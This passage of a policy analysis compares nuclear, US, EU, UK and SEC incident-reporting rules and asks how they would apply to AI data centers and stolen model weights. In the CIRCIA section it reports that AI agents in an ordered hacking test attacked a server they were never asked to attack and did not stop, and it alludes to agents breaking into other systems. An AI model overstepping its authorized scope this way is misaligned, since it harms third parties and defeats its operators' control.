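The NRC now wants to make the older channels the official route for cyber reports. An operator would report a cyberattack that "adversely impacted a safety or security function" under the safety rules or 73.1200, depending on which function it harmed. If the operator later learned that hackers had caused an event it had already reported, it would have to update the report. This requirement would be useful because a cyberattack can look like an equipment failure at first.

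The NRC presents the change as a simplification, but it would also narrow what plants must report. The proposed text drops the specific duties to report attacks that could have caused harm, suspected insider attacks and signs that an attack is being planned. Plants might still report some of these as suspicious activity. The deadline for reporting an attack that harmed a security function would increase from one hour to eight, unless the attack also met the test for a shorter deadline.

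Operators would also no longer send written reports after events they must phone in within 15 minutes or 8 hours. The NRC reasons that its own staff would rush to the site of an attack and document it, and that inspectors could look into minor weaknesses at their next routine visit. The first argument is strong, but relying on routine visits would replace a written explanation from every plant with whatever an inspector has time to write down.

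Operators could also discard old records much sooner. They must currently keep the log for three years after the last entry or until the license ends, whichever is later. The NRC would change "later" to "earlier", arguing that the current wording implies a duty to keep records after a license ends. But for a plant that runs for decades, the change would cut the retention period to three years.

Several of the proposed changes respond to industry complaints about the 2023 rule. Operators objected to some deadlines and definitions and to the procedure for contacting local control towers, and asked for exemptions. The proposal would drop disease-causing agents from the definition of contraband, since plant guards have no realistic way to detect them. It would also let operators change the order of their suspicious activity calls when circumstances justify it, and record a guard's misplaced weapon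 in the log unless the weapon is actually lost. These changes look reasonable, because the 2023 rule was too fussy in places.

The reporting changes are a small part of a package on plant security and drug testing, which the NRC expects to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. In the NRC press release, chairman Ho Nieh promised to remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the plan would let owners dramatically weaken their defenses against terrorists to save money. This objection is to the package as a whole, but if it is right about the defenses, good reporting would matter more, because weaker defenses would presumably fail more often.

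The proposed rule had apparently not become final by early December 2026. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, had set publication of the final rule for November 23. But the proposal came out about a month late, and in July the agency gave the public more time to comment, according to the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order. The existing deadlines, including the unused cyber ones, therefore seem to remain in force.

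### Keeping the reports secret

A good security report describes how to get past a plant's defenses, so the NRC protects such details as Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive unclassified information that operators must handle almost as if it were classified. They may store it only on computers with no network connection and must normally send it over encrypted equipment that the NRC has approved.

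An operator reporting a real event may disclose Safeguards Information over an ordinary phone line, because the NRC treats the event as an emergency. It should use secure equipment if that is within reach, but shouldn't miss the deadline while looking for it. This exception doesn't apply to drills. The operator must use a secure line for classified information. If that line is down, it must still report on time but leave out the classified details, unless the NRC orders it to disclose some of them.

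The 2026 proposal would loosen the everyday rules. Operators could use commercial encryption that meets a federal standard without asking the NRC first, and could view Safeguards Information on networked computers with suitable controls. One of the NRC's reasons is that plants have to defend only against attackers who do not work for a foreign state. That reason would not apply to AI facilities, where foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves.

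The 2023 rule's deadlines do not cover the loss or theft of Safeguards Information. Drafts of the rule would have covered it, but the NRC removed that requirement and left the matter to the procedures in each plant's security plan. A report of stolen plans of a plant's defenses may therefore reach the NRC by a different route from a report of a forged badge.

The NRC posts summaries of many event notifications on its website but withholds security details that could help an attacker. It also keeps one reporting threshold secret. A public rule requires operators to report within an hour if someone gets more than a certain quantity of explosives past the vehicle barrier, but the quantity depends on guides that the NRC does not release. A regulator of AI facilities could likewise withhold a threshold if publishing it would show intruders how much they could do without triggering a report.

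### How far the comparison with AI facilities goes

The nuclear rules for reporting physical security events would transfer to AI data centers with little change, because drones, intruders, forged badges and failed alarms are much the same problem at both kinds of site. The procedure, which requires a short first call, correction of any errors in it and a full report weeks later, would also transfer well. It would have suited the Medicare breach, where OpenAI's first notice needed correcting.

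The comparison is weaker for theft. Nuclear material is physical, so when somebody steals it, there is less of it left. The NRC can set thresholds in grams, and for some facilities the theft of just over 15 grams of plutonium requires a call within an hour. Copying model weights leaves the original in place. A one-hour deadline is of little use if the operator takes nineteen months to discover the theft, as Google did with its engineer. The NRC's cyber rule doesn't solve this problem, because its one-hour deadline depends on harm to a plant's functions, and a thief can copy an AI facility's most valuable file while every machine keeps working normally.

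The NRC's rules also assume human attackers. The one-hour deadline for theft and sabotage applies when there is reason to believe that "a person" was responsible, and under the intent test, operators only have to log innocent mistakes. An operator that applied this test to OpenAI's alert of June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, could have decided in good faith that nobody meant any harm and only logged the alert.

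A nuclear plant's license holder generally controls the whole site, but the license holder at an AI facility may know very little about what its tenants are doing. The closest parallel in the NRC's rules covers nuclear shipments, which a license holder may track through a separate control center. That center can report an attack on the license holder's behalf. An AI developer could similarly report a breach for the company that owns the building, but only if someone had arranged this beforehand.

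## What do critical-infrastructure rules require of a data center?

Critical infrastructure consists of the industries and services whose failure would badly harm a country, such as electricity, hospitals and, increasingly, computing. The European Union already requires commercial data centers to report serious incidents, using thresholds written specifically for them. The United States passed its reporting law, CIRCIA, in 2022, but the rule implementing it was still unfinished in November 2026, and the draft has no criteria specific to data centers. Both regimes apply to companies rather than to particular sites, so they fit AI facilities less closely than the nuclear rules do.

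### What US companies would have to report

CIRCIA requires a company to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The ransom deadline applies even if the attack was too minor to report on its own. According to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, the law grew out of concern that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major hacks.

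Congress left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents the law covers. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (April 2024), would require covered companies to report any "substantial cyber incident", meaning one that causes at least one of the four kinds of harm below. The last column gives invented examples.

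| Kind of harm | CISA's examples | How it might happen at an AI facility |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems | A large data theft; a long denial-of-service attack | An intruder copies model weights to an outside server |
| Serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations | A hack that makes a chemical release more likely | Hackers disable the cooling controls and equipment overheats |
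| Disruption of the company's ability to do business or deliver services | Ransomware that locks a company out of its industrial controls | Tenants cannot reach their rented chips for a day |
| Unauthorized access through a compromised cloud provider, other data host or supplier | A tampered software update that lets an intruder in, even if nobody knows of any theft | A tampered update to remote-management software opens the servers to an intruder |

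CISA would require companies to report unauthorized access gained through a supplier whether or not the harm is substantial, because a compromised supplier can expose thousands of companies even if each loses little. For other kinds of harm, the company would have to judge whether the damage was significant enough to report.

Copying model weights would probably count as a reportable incident even if every service stayed up. CISA treats a meaningful theft of data as a substantial loss of confidentiality. Its examples include downloading sensitive data to a flash drive or online storage account without permission, which is close to what the Google engineer did. But CISA would judge the loss partly by the volume of data, and a terabyte is small for a data center. An operator that looked mainly at volume could underestimate the loss of a model that cost a great deal to train.

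The harm must also have happened, because CISA concluded that the law doesn't let it require reports of incidents that only threatened harm. A data center would normally not have to report failed break-ins, blocked phishing emails or missing passwords that nobody used. The NRC's unused cyber rule is broader because it also covers attacks that could have caused harm.

A company would have to report if it reasonably believed that the harm had occurred and that someone might have acted without lawful authority, even if it did not yet know the cause. If the company shut down its own systems to contain an attack, the resulting outage could be reportable.

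### Hacking tests and the good-faith exemption

CISA would exempt incidents caused in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, such as an authorized hacking test that accidentally does real damage. It would also exempt lawful government activity and extortion threats that nobody carries out.

The exemption could have excused OpenAI from reporting the takeover of its package server, because OpenAI had ordered the hacking test. A regulator could answer that OpenAI never asked the agents to attack that server. CISA expects good-faith researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a weakness, which OpenAI's agents did not do. The exemption makes sense for human testers but would need rewriting for AI agents that exceed their instructions.

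CIRCIA's exception for requested security tests would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the company had not requested a test. If CIRCIA had been in effect and had covered Hugging Face, the company would have had until about July 16 to report the intrusion, which it detected around July 13. Its report to law enforcement would not have excused it from reporting to CISA.

### Would CIRCIA cover an AI data center?

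The proposed rule covers a company in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if it is large or meets a test for its kind of business. CISA interprets the sectors broadly, using plans written jointly by government and industry that include restaurants, casinos and funeral homes. A company that runs large computing facilities would presumably be covered.

A company counts as large if it exceeds the federal small-business limit for its industry. For data processing and hosting, that limit has been $40 million in annual receipts. A 10-megawatt facility holds about 8,000 H100 chips. If each chip rented for $2 an hour all year, the operator would take in about $140 million (8,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2). It would exceed the limit even if it rented out only a third of that capacity. A company that only leased out the building would earn much less from the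 same site, so a small one might fall below the limit.

The tests for particular businesses are less helpful. CISA's list for information technology covers companies that:

- knowingly supply technology or services to the federal government
- sell or maintain software with special privileges, such as control over access to data
- make or integrate equipment for industrial control systems
- perform functions related to internet domain names

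None of these mentions data centers, cloud services or AI models. The largest cloud providers and several AI developers sell to the federal government, so the rule would cover them anyway. But a specialist provider that rents chips only to private AI companies might be covered solely because of its size.

CISA also reads "entity" in the law to mean a legal person or organization, not a building or facility. If three companies share a site, each has to work out separately whether it is covered and whether it has suffered a reportable incident. A facility license could avoid this by naming one company that must make sure incidents are reported.

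### Cloud providers and their customers

CISA would require an AI developer covered by the rule to report an intrusion that came through its cloud provider. The provider would have to report only if the rule also covered it and it suffered one of the four harms itself. Those harms could include a substantial disruption of its own business from the combined effects on its customers.

CISA wants customers to report such incidents because it would otherwise miss attacks that begin at another company. Reports from many customers would also show how far an attack had spread. These reports are a reasonable way to measure the damage but a poor way to learn how the intruder got in, because an AI developer may know that its weights were stolen without knowing which of the provider's systems failed. Other operators most need to know which system failed.

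CISA recognized part of this problem and asked for comments on incidents that start at a supplier the rule doesn't cover. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) advises companies to require prompt notification in their supplier contracts. A large AI developer could probably obtain such a clause, but a startup competing for scarce chips might have to accept the provider's terms.

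The proposal would let a company authorize someone else, such as a tenant, to file a report on its behalf, but the company would remain responsible for meeting its duty to report.

### What goes into the report

Companies would file through a form on CISA's website. They would have to provide the following information, as far as it was available and applicable:

- which systems were affected, what they do and where they are
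- when the incident began, when the company detected it and how long any intruder had access
- what kinds of information someone accessed or took
- which vulnerabilities the attacker used, including product names and versions
- what defenses the company had and how it responded
- traces of the attack, samples of any malicious software and anything known about the attacker
- the effect on the company's operations, and information that helps CISA assess harm to national security or public safety

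The company would have to update CISA promptly whenever it learned something substantially new or different, until it told CISA that it had fully resolved the incident.

CISA could use product names and versions to warn other operators about a flaw without waiting for a full investigation. But some participants at CISA's public meetings objected that a collection of companies' system designs, defenses and unrepaired weaknesses would be a security risk. Fein and colleagues report that CISA acknowledged the concern and seemed open to asking for less. The objection is serious for AI facilities because foreign intelligence services would want such a file. An initial report could probably omit the full system design without making a warning less useful.

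The list has no questions specific to AI. After a theft of weights, officials would want to know which model was taken, how capable it is and whether the thief could use the copy. The theft would be much less urgent if the weights were encrypted and the keys were safe. A company could include these details in the general description, but it might not think to under pressure.

### The fight over size and scope

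At the public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked CISA to narrow the rule, and many wanted the agency to drop the size test. Several warned that the definition of an incident would overwhelm CISA with reports of little value. CISA asked in response for specific wording and objective criteria, but promised no changes.

The critics have a point that being large doesn't make a company critical. The size test would cover a big restaurant chain even if a hack of its payroll system posed no danger to the country. CISA responds that it needs many reports to spot patterns and warn others. It also argues that it has to ask a wide range of companies because the law already restricts which incidents it can ask about. A security executive put the number of covered organizations at about 316,000 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

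CISA expected more than 200,000 reports and total costs above $2.6 billion through 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is about two reports for every three organizations, which doesn't seem like many. The cost works out to roughly $13,000 per report, but CISA attributes much of the early private cost to companies learning the rule. Covering fewer companies might therefore save more money than exempting more incidents.

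The best compromise for AI facilities would be to drop or narrow the size test and add a specific test for large computing facilities. Dropping the size test without adding the new one could exempt a specialist AI cloud company with no federal customers, even if it held several developers' most valuable models.

### A rule that keeps slipping

CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for a final rule and then a May 2026 target. In February it announced public meetings on the rule. Mayer Brown's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input on CIRCIA Implementation* (2026) gives March and early April as the expected dates, but a funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, delayed the meetings until June. The government then set a September target for the rule and missed that too.

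CISA sent the final draft of its CIRCIA incident reporting rule to the White House for review on October 1. The text was still not public on October 6, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley. Shortly before, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said that "a lot of attention" went into making the rule fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). It is unknown how much CISA changed the rule's scope.

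*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on November 10. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until December 30. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Everyone else can report voluntarily, using a form that CISA expanded on November 9 with more precise questions, including whether an insider was involved.

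### Europe's thresholds for data centers

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, names both data center and cloud providers among the companies it covers. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies and requires a series of reports to a national authority or incident response team:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, saying whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the effects could cross borders.
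2. A notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of the severity and any available traces of the attack.
3. A final report within a month of the notification, covering the likely cause and the remedies.

If the incident is still going on after a month, the company sends a progress report, then files the final report after dealing with it. The authorities should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible and give advice if the company asks, so the warning can also help the company.

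The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines which incidents are significant for these providers. It took effect on November 7, 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. The table shows the thresholds for data centers and cloud services. "Many users" means more than 5 percent of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

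| Event | Data center provider | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | Any length | More than 30 minutes |
| Limited service | More than an hour | More than an hour, for many users |
| Suspected malicious compromise of data related to the service | Any | Any |
| Other compromise of such data | No specific threshold | If it affects many users |
| Compromised physical access to a data center | Any | No specific threshold |

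The rule on physical access is unusually strict because it applies even without an outage, theft or damage. An intruder who walked among the servers and left without touching anything would probably trigger a report. CIRCIA would probably not cover that event, because no information system was harmed. The wording leaves unclear whether a facility must report a forged badge that guards spot at the gate, and a license condition should settle such cases explicitly.

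An incident at either kind of provider also counts if it causes or could cause a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if it could expose the provider's own trade secrets. Successful and apparently malicious access counts if it could cause severe disruption. The Commission's example is an intruder who gets into a network and stays there to disrupt it later. Two or more smaller incidents within six months count together if they have the same apparent cause and jointly exceed the financial threshold.

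The EU rules therefore cover some near misses better than CIRCIA does. A blocked attempt to steal a provider's own model could qualify if it had been capable of succeeding. But companies and regulators would often disagree about what an attack was capable of, especially when the company's defenses worked.

### When the European clock starts

The EU deadlines start when the company has a "reasonable degree of certainty", after a timely first assessment, that a significant incident has occurred. The company must investigate a warning from a customer or journalist, but the warning alone doesn't start the deadlines. This gives staff some time to rule out a false alarm, but it also makes it easier for a slow company to excuse a delay.

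Suppose that staff notice a strange data transfer at 8 a.m. on Monday. By 6 p.m. they reasonably believe that an intruder has copied sensitive files, and by noon on Tuesday they are reasonably certain. The proposed US rule would require a report by 6 p.m. on Thursday. NIS2 would require an early warning sooner, by noon on Wednesday, but the fuller notification later, by noon on Friday.

### Theft from a tenant in Europe

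The EU rules are easiest to apply to stolen weights when the provider owns them, because the weights would normally be its trade secrets. If the weights belong to a tenant, a cloud provider might still have to report the theft as a malicious compromise of data related to its service. It is much less clear that a tenant's weights are data related to the service when a company supplies only the building and power.

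Such a company may not know about the theft. EUDCA, the European data center industry's association, argued in response to what appears to be an earlier draft of the thresholds that operators of shared data centers promise never to access customers' servers, so they cannot see compromised traffic or storage inside them. The draft would also have covered any failure to meet customer agreements, however small, and EUDCA wanted only severe failures to be reported.

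The first objection is convincing, because a government shouldn't require a building operator to inspect every tenant's files just to meet a reporting deadline. The final thresholds nevertheless include malicious compromise of data. For AI facilities, it would be better to require the tenant to report what happened to its model and the building operator to report what happened to its doors, cameras and power. A license could require both companies to cooperate.

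A theft that meets none of the other thresholds might still meet the financial one, which counts lost revenue, compensation to customers, and legal and investigation costs. The threshold of half a million euros is very low for a large AI facility, and losing one major tenant could cost far more. An operator that learned of a serious theft would therefore struggle to argue that its potential loss was too small to report.

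A larger gap in NIS2 is that its data center category excludes sites that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own building might still fall under another category, for instance if it also sells cloud services. Otherwise, NIS2 could leave out the kind of facility an AI license would be meant to cover.

The Commission has proposed changes, but they wouldn't obviously close this gap. In November 2025 it proposed a single online entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. In January 2026 it proposed amendments to NIS2 to clarify its scope, ease the burden on smaller companies and improve data collection on ransomware.

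### The British bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would cover data centers with at least 1 megawatt of power for computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if the company uses the site only for itself. A developer's private facility would reach the 10-megawatt threshold with about 8,000 H100s.

The bill would extend reporting beyond outages to incidents that compromise the security of the systems behind a service. Operators would have to send the regulator a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a full notification within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Data centers would also have to tell customers likely to be harmed.

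The bill had its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026. Parliament may have changed its details since then, and most of the new duties would need further regulations before they applied.

### What the rules miss at an AI facility

The most obvious omission is an attack launched from the facility, as in the Medicare breach. CIRCIA would require a covered victim to report the attack, not the company whose agent broke in. The EU thresholds mostly concern harm to the provider's own data, services and finances. An AI developer could therefore discover that its agents had hacked somebody else and have no clear duty under either set of rules to tell anyone.

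CIRCIA and the EU rules also leave out most weaknesses that staff find before an attacker does. An operator might learn that, for the past year, anyone with a maintenance account could have copied every model in the building. If the logs showed no theft, CIRCIA would not require a report. The EU rules probably wouldn't either, because a weakness alone is not usually an incident. Incomplete logs would make the case harder, because a theft might have gone unrecorded.

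## What has the SEC's public disclosure rule achieved?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, makes listed companies tell the public about serious cyber incidents, whereas reports to CISA under CIRCIA would be confidential. The SEC's rule took effect on December 18, 2023. A few dozen companies have made disclosures under it, quickly but with little detail. There is no sign so far that companies disclose more incidents than they did before it, and by May 2026 the SEC had not penalized anyone for breaking the rule.

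### What a listed company must disclose

Listed companies announce important events on Form 8-K, and Item 1.05 of the form covers material cybersecurity incidents. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. If the company doesn't know some of this at the deadline, it must file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

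Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to care about it when deciding whether to invest, or if it would significantly change the "total mix" of what investors know. The test comes from Supreme Court cases and has no dollar threshold. The SEC (2023) declined to add one when it adopted the rule, because some serious harms, such as a damaged reputation, are hard to quantify.

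The deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, so the company partly controls when the deadline starts. It must decide "without unreasonable delay". Postponing a board committee's meeting or lengthening internal deadlines to gain time would break this rule. The SEC also warned that a company may know enough to decide before its investigation ends, especially if an intruder has reached its "crown jewels", which for an AI developer would surely include its model weights.

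A company may leave out technical details of its systems, weaknesses and planned response if publishing them would hamper that response. The SEC had originally proposed that companies also state whether the incident was still going on, whether anyone had stolen data and whether they had fixed the problem. It dropped all three requirements after commenters objected that such details would help attackers. It also dropped a proposed duty to disclose small incidents that become material in combination. The resulting disclosures are safer to publish, but another operator could rarely use them to check for the same flaw.

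### Delays for national security

The US Attorney General can delay a filing by notifying the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, with an extension of up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify a further 60 days. Any delay beyond 120 days needs an order from the SEC.

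A company's request to delay disclosure goes first to the FBI, which may refer it to the Justice Department, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The department considers whether disclosure would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is, so even a very dangerous theft of weights might not qualify. A company would have a better case for delay if disclosure would reveal a flaw that nobody can yet repair and that other attackers would then look for.

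The Justice Department does not appear to have published how many disclosures it has delayed. In June 2024 Matthew Olsen, who then led its national security division, said the department had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions". In one public case, AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its call records, which it kept on another company's cloud platform. The department approved delays on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12, 84 days after learning of the claim.

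The hackers had taken phone and text records for nearly all of AT&T's customers, including government accounts, but AT&T wrote that it had not determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. SEC staff asked why it had then used Item 1.05, which is meant for material incidents. According to *Lessons Learned* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, AT&T argued that an incident can be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed. The Justice Department had treated public disclosure of the theft as a risk to national security or public safety.

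### Filings that reported nothing material

AT&T's filing was not unusual. Morrison (2024), in *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*, cites an analysis of the first 11 companies to file, nine of which identified no material impact. Those nine used a form meant for material incidents to disclose incidents they had not found to be material. They probably did this out of caution, since companies don't get in trouble for disclosing too early.

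On May 21, 2024, the director of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to stop. They should use another item, such as the catch-all Item 8.01, for incidents that were not material or that they had not yet assessed. The staff then sent 14 letters questioning filings. Debevoise counted companies before and after the statement, through the end of 2024:

| | Before the statement | After the statement |
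|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that identified a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

After the guidance, the share of Item 1.05 filers that immediately identified a material impact rose from 12 percent to 56 percent, although there were few filings. Companies kept disclosing incidents at about the same pace, roughly five a month across both items. The guidance seems to have made the Item 1.05 label more accurate without discouraging disclosure. But filing under Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline, so most of these disclosures now depend on the company's goodwill or caution.

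Few of the thousands of listed companies have used Item 1.05 since. By May 2026 Debevoise's tracker listed 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, according to compliancehub.wiki (2026), and few of those that filed voluntarily under Item 8.01 later reported a material incident. A study of share prices found 36 companies under Item 1.05 by November 2025, so the two counts must differ in how filings were defined or collected.

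A longer series suggests that the rule did not produce a surge in disclosures of cyber incidents. In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 292,984 filings from January 2022 to June 2026. They found 309 about cyber incidents, of which 48 used Item 1.05. Roughly two-thirds of the cyber-incident filings made after the rule took effect appeared under other items.

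These figures imply that filings fell from about seven a month in the two years before the rule took effect (about 165 in total) to about five a month in the 30 months after (about 144). The estimate is rough because a stronger model judged only 73 percent of the system's labels correct across all subjects. The number of serious attacks may also have changed. Still, if the rule had uncovered many hidden incidents, filings should have risen.

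### How much investors learn

Companies have at least filed quickly. In the first year, the median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident, and the average was 7.9 days. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, although the deadline would usually have been later.

The filings are less impressive on substance. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave only the bare minimum of detail. In Debevoise's count, 20 companies reported that data had been accessed or stolen. Six of them described the data in their first filing, and nine did so only in an amendment. One company blamed a foreign state and later corrected this to a criminal group. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found more detail in recent filings, so quality may be improving.

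*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 filings under Item 1.05. The filing companies' shares fell 3.07 percent on average from the day before a filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49 percent, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43 percent.

Block did not subtract movements in the wider market, which could have pushed the results either way. Block also counted each filing as a separate incident, although some were probably updates. UnitedHealth's three filings, for example, appear to concern a single attack. A fall after a filing doesn't show that the rule caused it, because the company might have disclosed the attack anyway.

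If the difference by size is real, an AI facility operator worth $1 billion would lose about $75 million in market value by disclosing an incident, which gives it a strong reason to decide that the incident is immaterial. A giant cloud provider would lose nothing noticeable, so its share price would give it little reason to improve its security.

### A complaint from the hackers

In November 2023 a ransomware gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat, filed a complaint with the SEC against MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders. The gang said it had stolen data from the company and accused it of failing to disclose the breach within four days. The gang then posted evidence of the complaint online to pressure the company to pay.

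The complaint was wrong about the law, because companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until December 18, and the four-day deadline would have run from a decision that the incident was material. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence that the intruder reached its main customer platforms, and that the interruption to its business was minimal. The SEC is not known to have acted on the complaint.

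A disclosure deadline gives extortionists another threat to make, and critics of public disclosure cite the episode for that reason. But the threat is much weaker against a company that has already reported. Attackers may even help enforce a reporting duty by telling the regulator about breaches it would otherwise miss, though thieves working for a foreign intelligence service are unlikely to do so.

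### Lawsuits under older rules

The SEC's main penalties for cyber disclosures concern incidents that predate Item 1.05. In December 2024 Flagstar, a bank, agreed to pay $3.5 million over a filing about a 2021 attack. It had reported "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information", but the SEC said it had learned a day earlier that the attackers had taken customer data. Flagstar neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC also faulted the bank for having no guidance on who should judge materiality or how. A license could require an operator to settle both questions in advance.

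The SEC's most ambitious case failed. Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, whose customers included US government agencies, and the attack came to light in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including one that poor cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls. A claim about the security statement on SolarWinds' website survived, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

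Under the judge's reasoning, the SEC can punish a company for misleading investors about its security, but it has no clear power under the accounting provision to punish weak security itself. A facility license could set security requirements directly, so the regulator would not have to prove that anyone misled investors.

compliancehub.wiki expected enforcement of Item 1.05 itself to begin in 2026 or 2027. That looks optimistic, given that the SEC has abandoned its leading cyber case and that its current chair, Paul Atkins, wants to cut disclosure requirements. The rule was also lenient from the start. A company that files late keeps its access to a simplified procedure for selling new securities, and has limited protection from fraud claims over the missed filing.

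### The campaign for repeal

The SEC argued that the rule was needed because companies disclosed too few incidents, in inconsistent ways and at different times. Delay also lets people who know about a breach trade before other investors find out. Confidential reports to CISA would not solve either problem, because they are meant to help the government respond to attacks, not to inform shareholders.

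In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the incident disclosure rule. They argued that the rule puts victims of cyberattacks at greater risk, according to *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025), a statement by SIFMA, one of the five. They also complained that criminals use the rule for extortion and that the national security delay is too narrow and complicated.

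Their complaint about the delay is partly justified, since a company under attack has only days to persuade the FBI and the Justice Department to allow one. The claim that disclosure endangers victims is harder to assess. The final rule lets companies withhold the details most useful to an attacker, and the evidence of harm is mostly anecdotes like MeridianLink's. Banks would also lose less from repeal than the public would in other industries, because banks must already notify their own regulators of serious incidents within 36 hours, while an AI company might have no comparable duty.

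In April 2026 the same groups answered a request for comments from Atkins. The securities law blog freewritings.law reports that they asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the related annual cyber risk disclosures, or else to narrow both and add safe harbors for forward-looking statements.

In May the SEC proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) places this proposal in a broader effort by Atkins to refocus disclosure on materiality and cost. In September the SEC (2026) also proposed to rescind its rule on shareholder proposals. As of early December, it does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05, so the duty remains in force. Item 1.05 already depends on materiality, which may give it a better chance of surviving.

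### Would the rule reveal a theft of model weights?

The SEC's rule might not require a company to disclose the theft of an AI model if the company is large enough. Suppose a stolen model cost $2 billion to train and its owner is worth $3 trillion. The training cost is less than 0.1 percent of the company's value, and the company can still use the original. The theft could still be material if it destroyed a competitive advantage or led to lawsuits. But harm to the public counts only if it affects the company enough to matter to investors. A stolen model that helps a hostile state build weapons could do enormous damage without reducing its owner's profits.

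In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed under Item 1.05 that Russian state hackers had accessed senior executives' email, and in March it added that they had also accessed some of its source code. The company reported no material impact on its operations. In April CISA ordered federal agencies to take protective measures, because the theft of their correspondence with Microsoft posed a "grave and unacceptable risk". Under the SEC staff's later guidance, a company in Microsoft's position could file voluntarily under Item 8.01 or stay silent.

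Some listed companies disclose thefts of secrets. Amgen, a drug company, reported the theft of patient information and proprietary data from cloud servers, according to Claims Journal's *Amgen Reports Theft of Patient Data in Cyber Incident* (2026). But companies usually have to disclose a theft of patient data even without the SEC's rule, because health privacy law requires notice to the patients. A theft of model weights may involve no medical records, in which case that law would not require notice.

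Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so the rule now applies to a company whose main business is its AI models. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a theft of its best model was immaterial. The rule does not apply to private companies with no publicly traded securities, however valuable their models are. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private in July 2026, so Item 1.05 did not require either to disclose that month's break-in.

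The rule also leaves a gap when one company stores its data on another's servers. The SEC rejected requests to exempt incidents on other companies' systems, reasoning that investors care about stolen data wherever a company stores it. The cloud provider, its customer, both or neither may have to file. If thieves copy a privately held customer's model weights from a listed provider's servers, the customer has no duty to file, and the provider only has to consider whether the theft matters to its own investors. The provider also generally doesn't have to make special inquiries of other companies.

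A license could require a company to report such a theft confidentially without triggering an immediate SEC filing. Companies may alert the government and other operators before deciding whether an incident is material, and the SEC has confirmed that this alone does not start the four-day filing deadline. But once a listed operator decides that a theft is material, a licensing regulator that wanted to keep it secret would have to ask the Attorney General for a delay.

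## What must be reported under AI laws, bills and chip-export rules?

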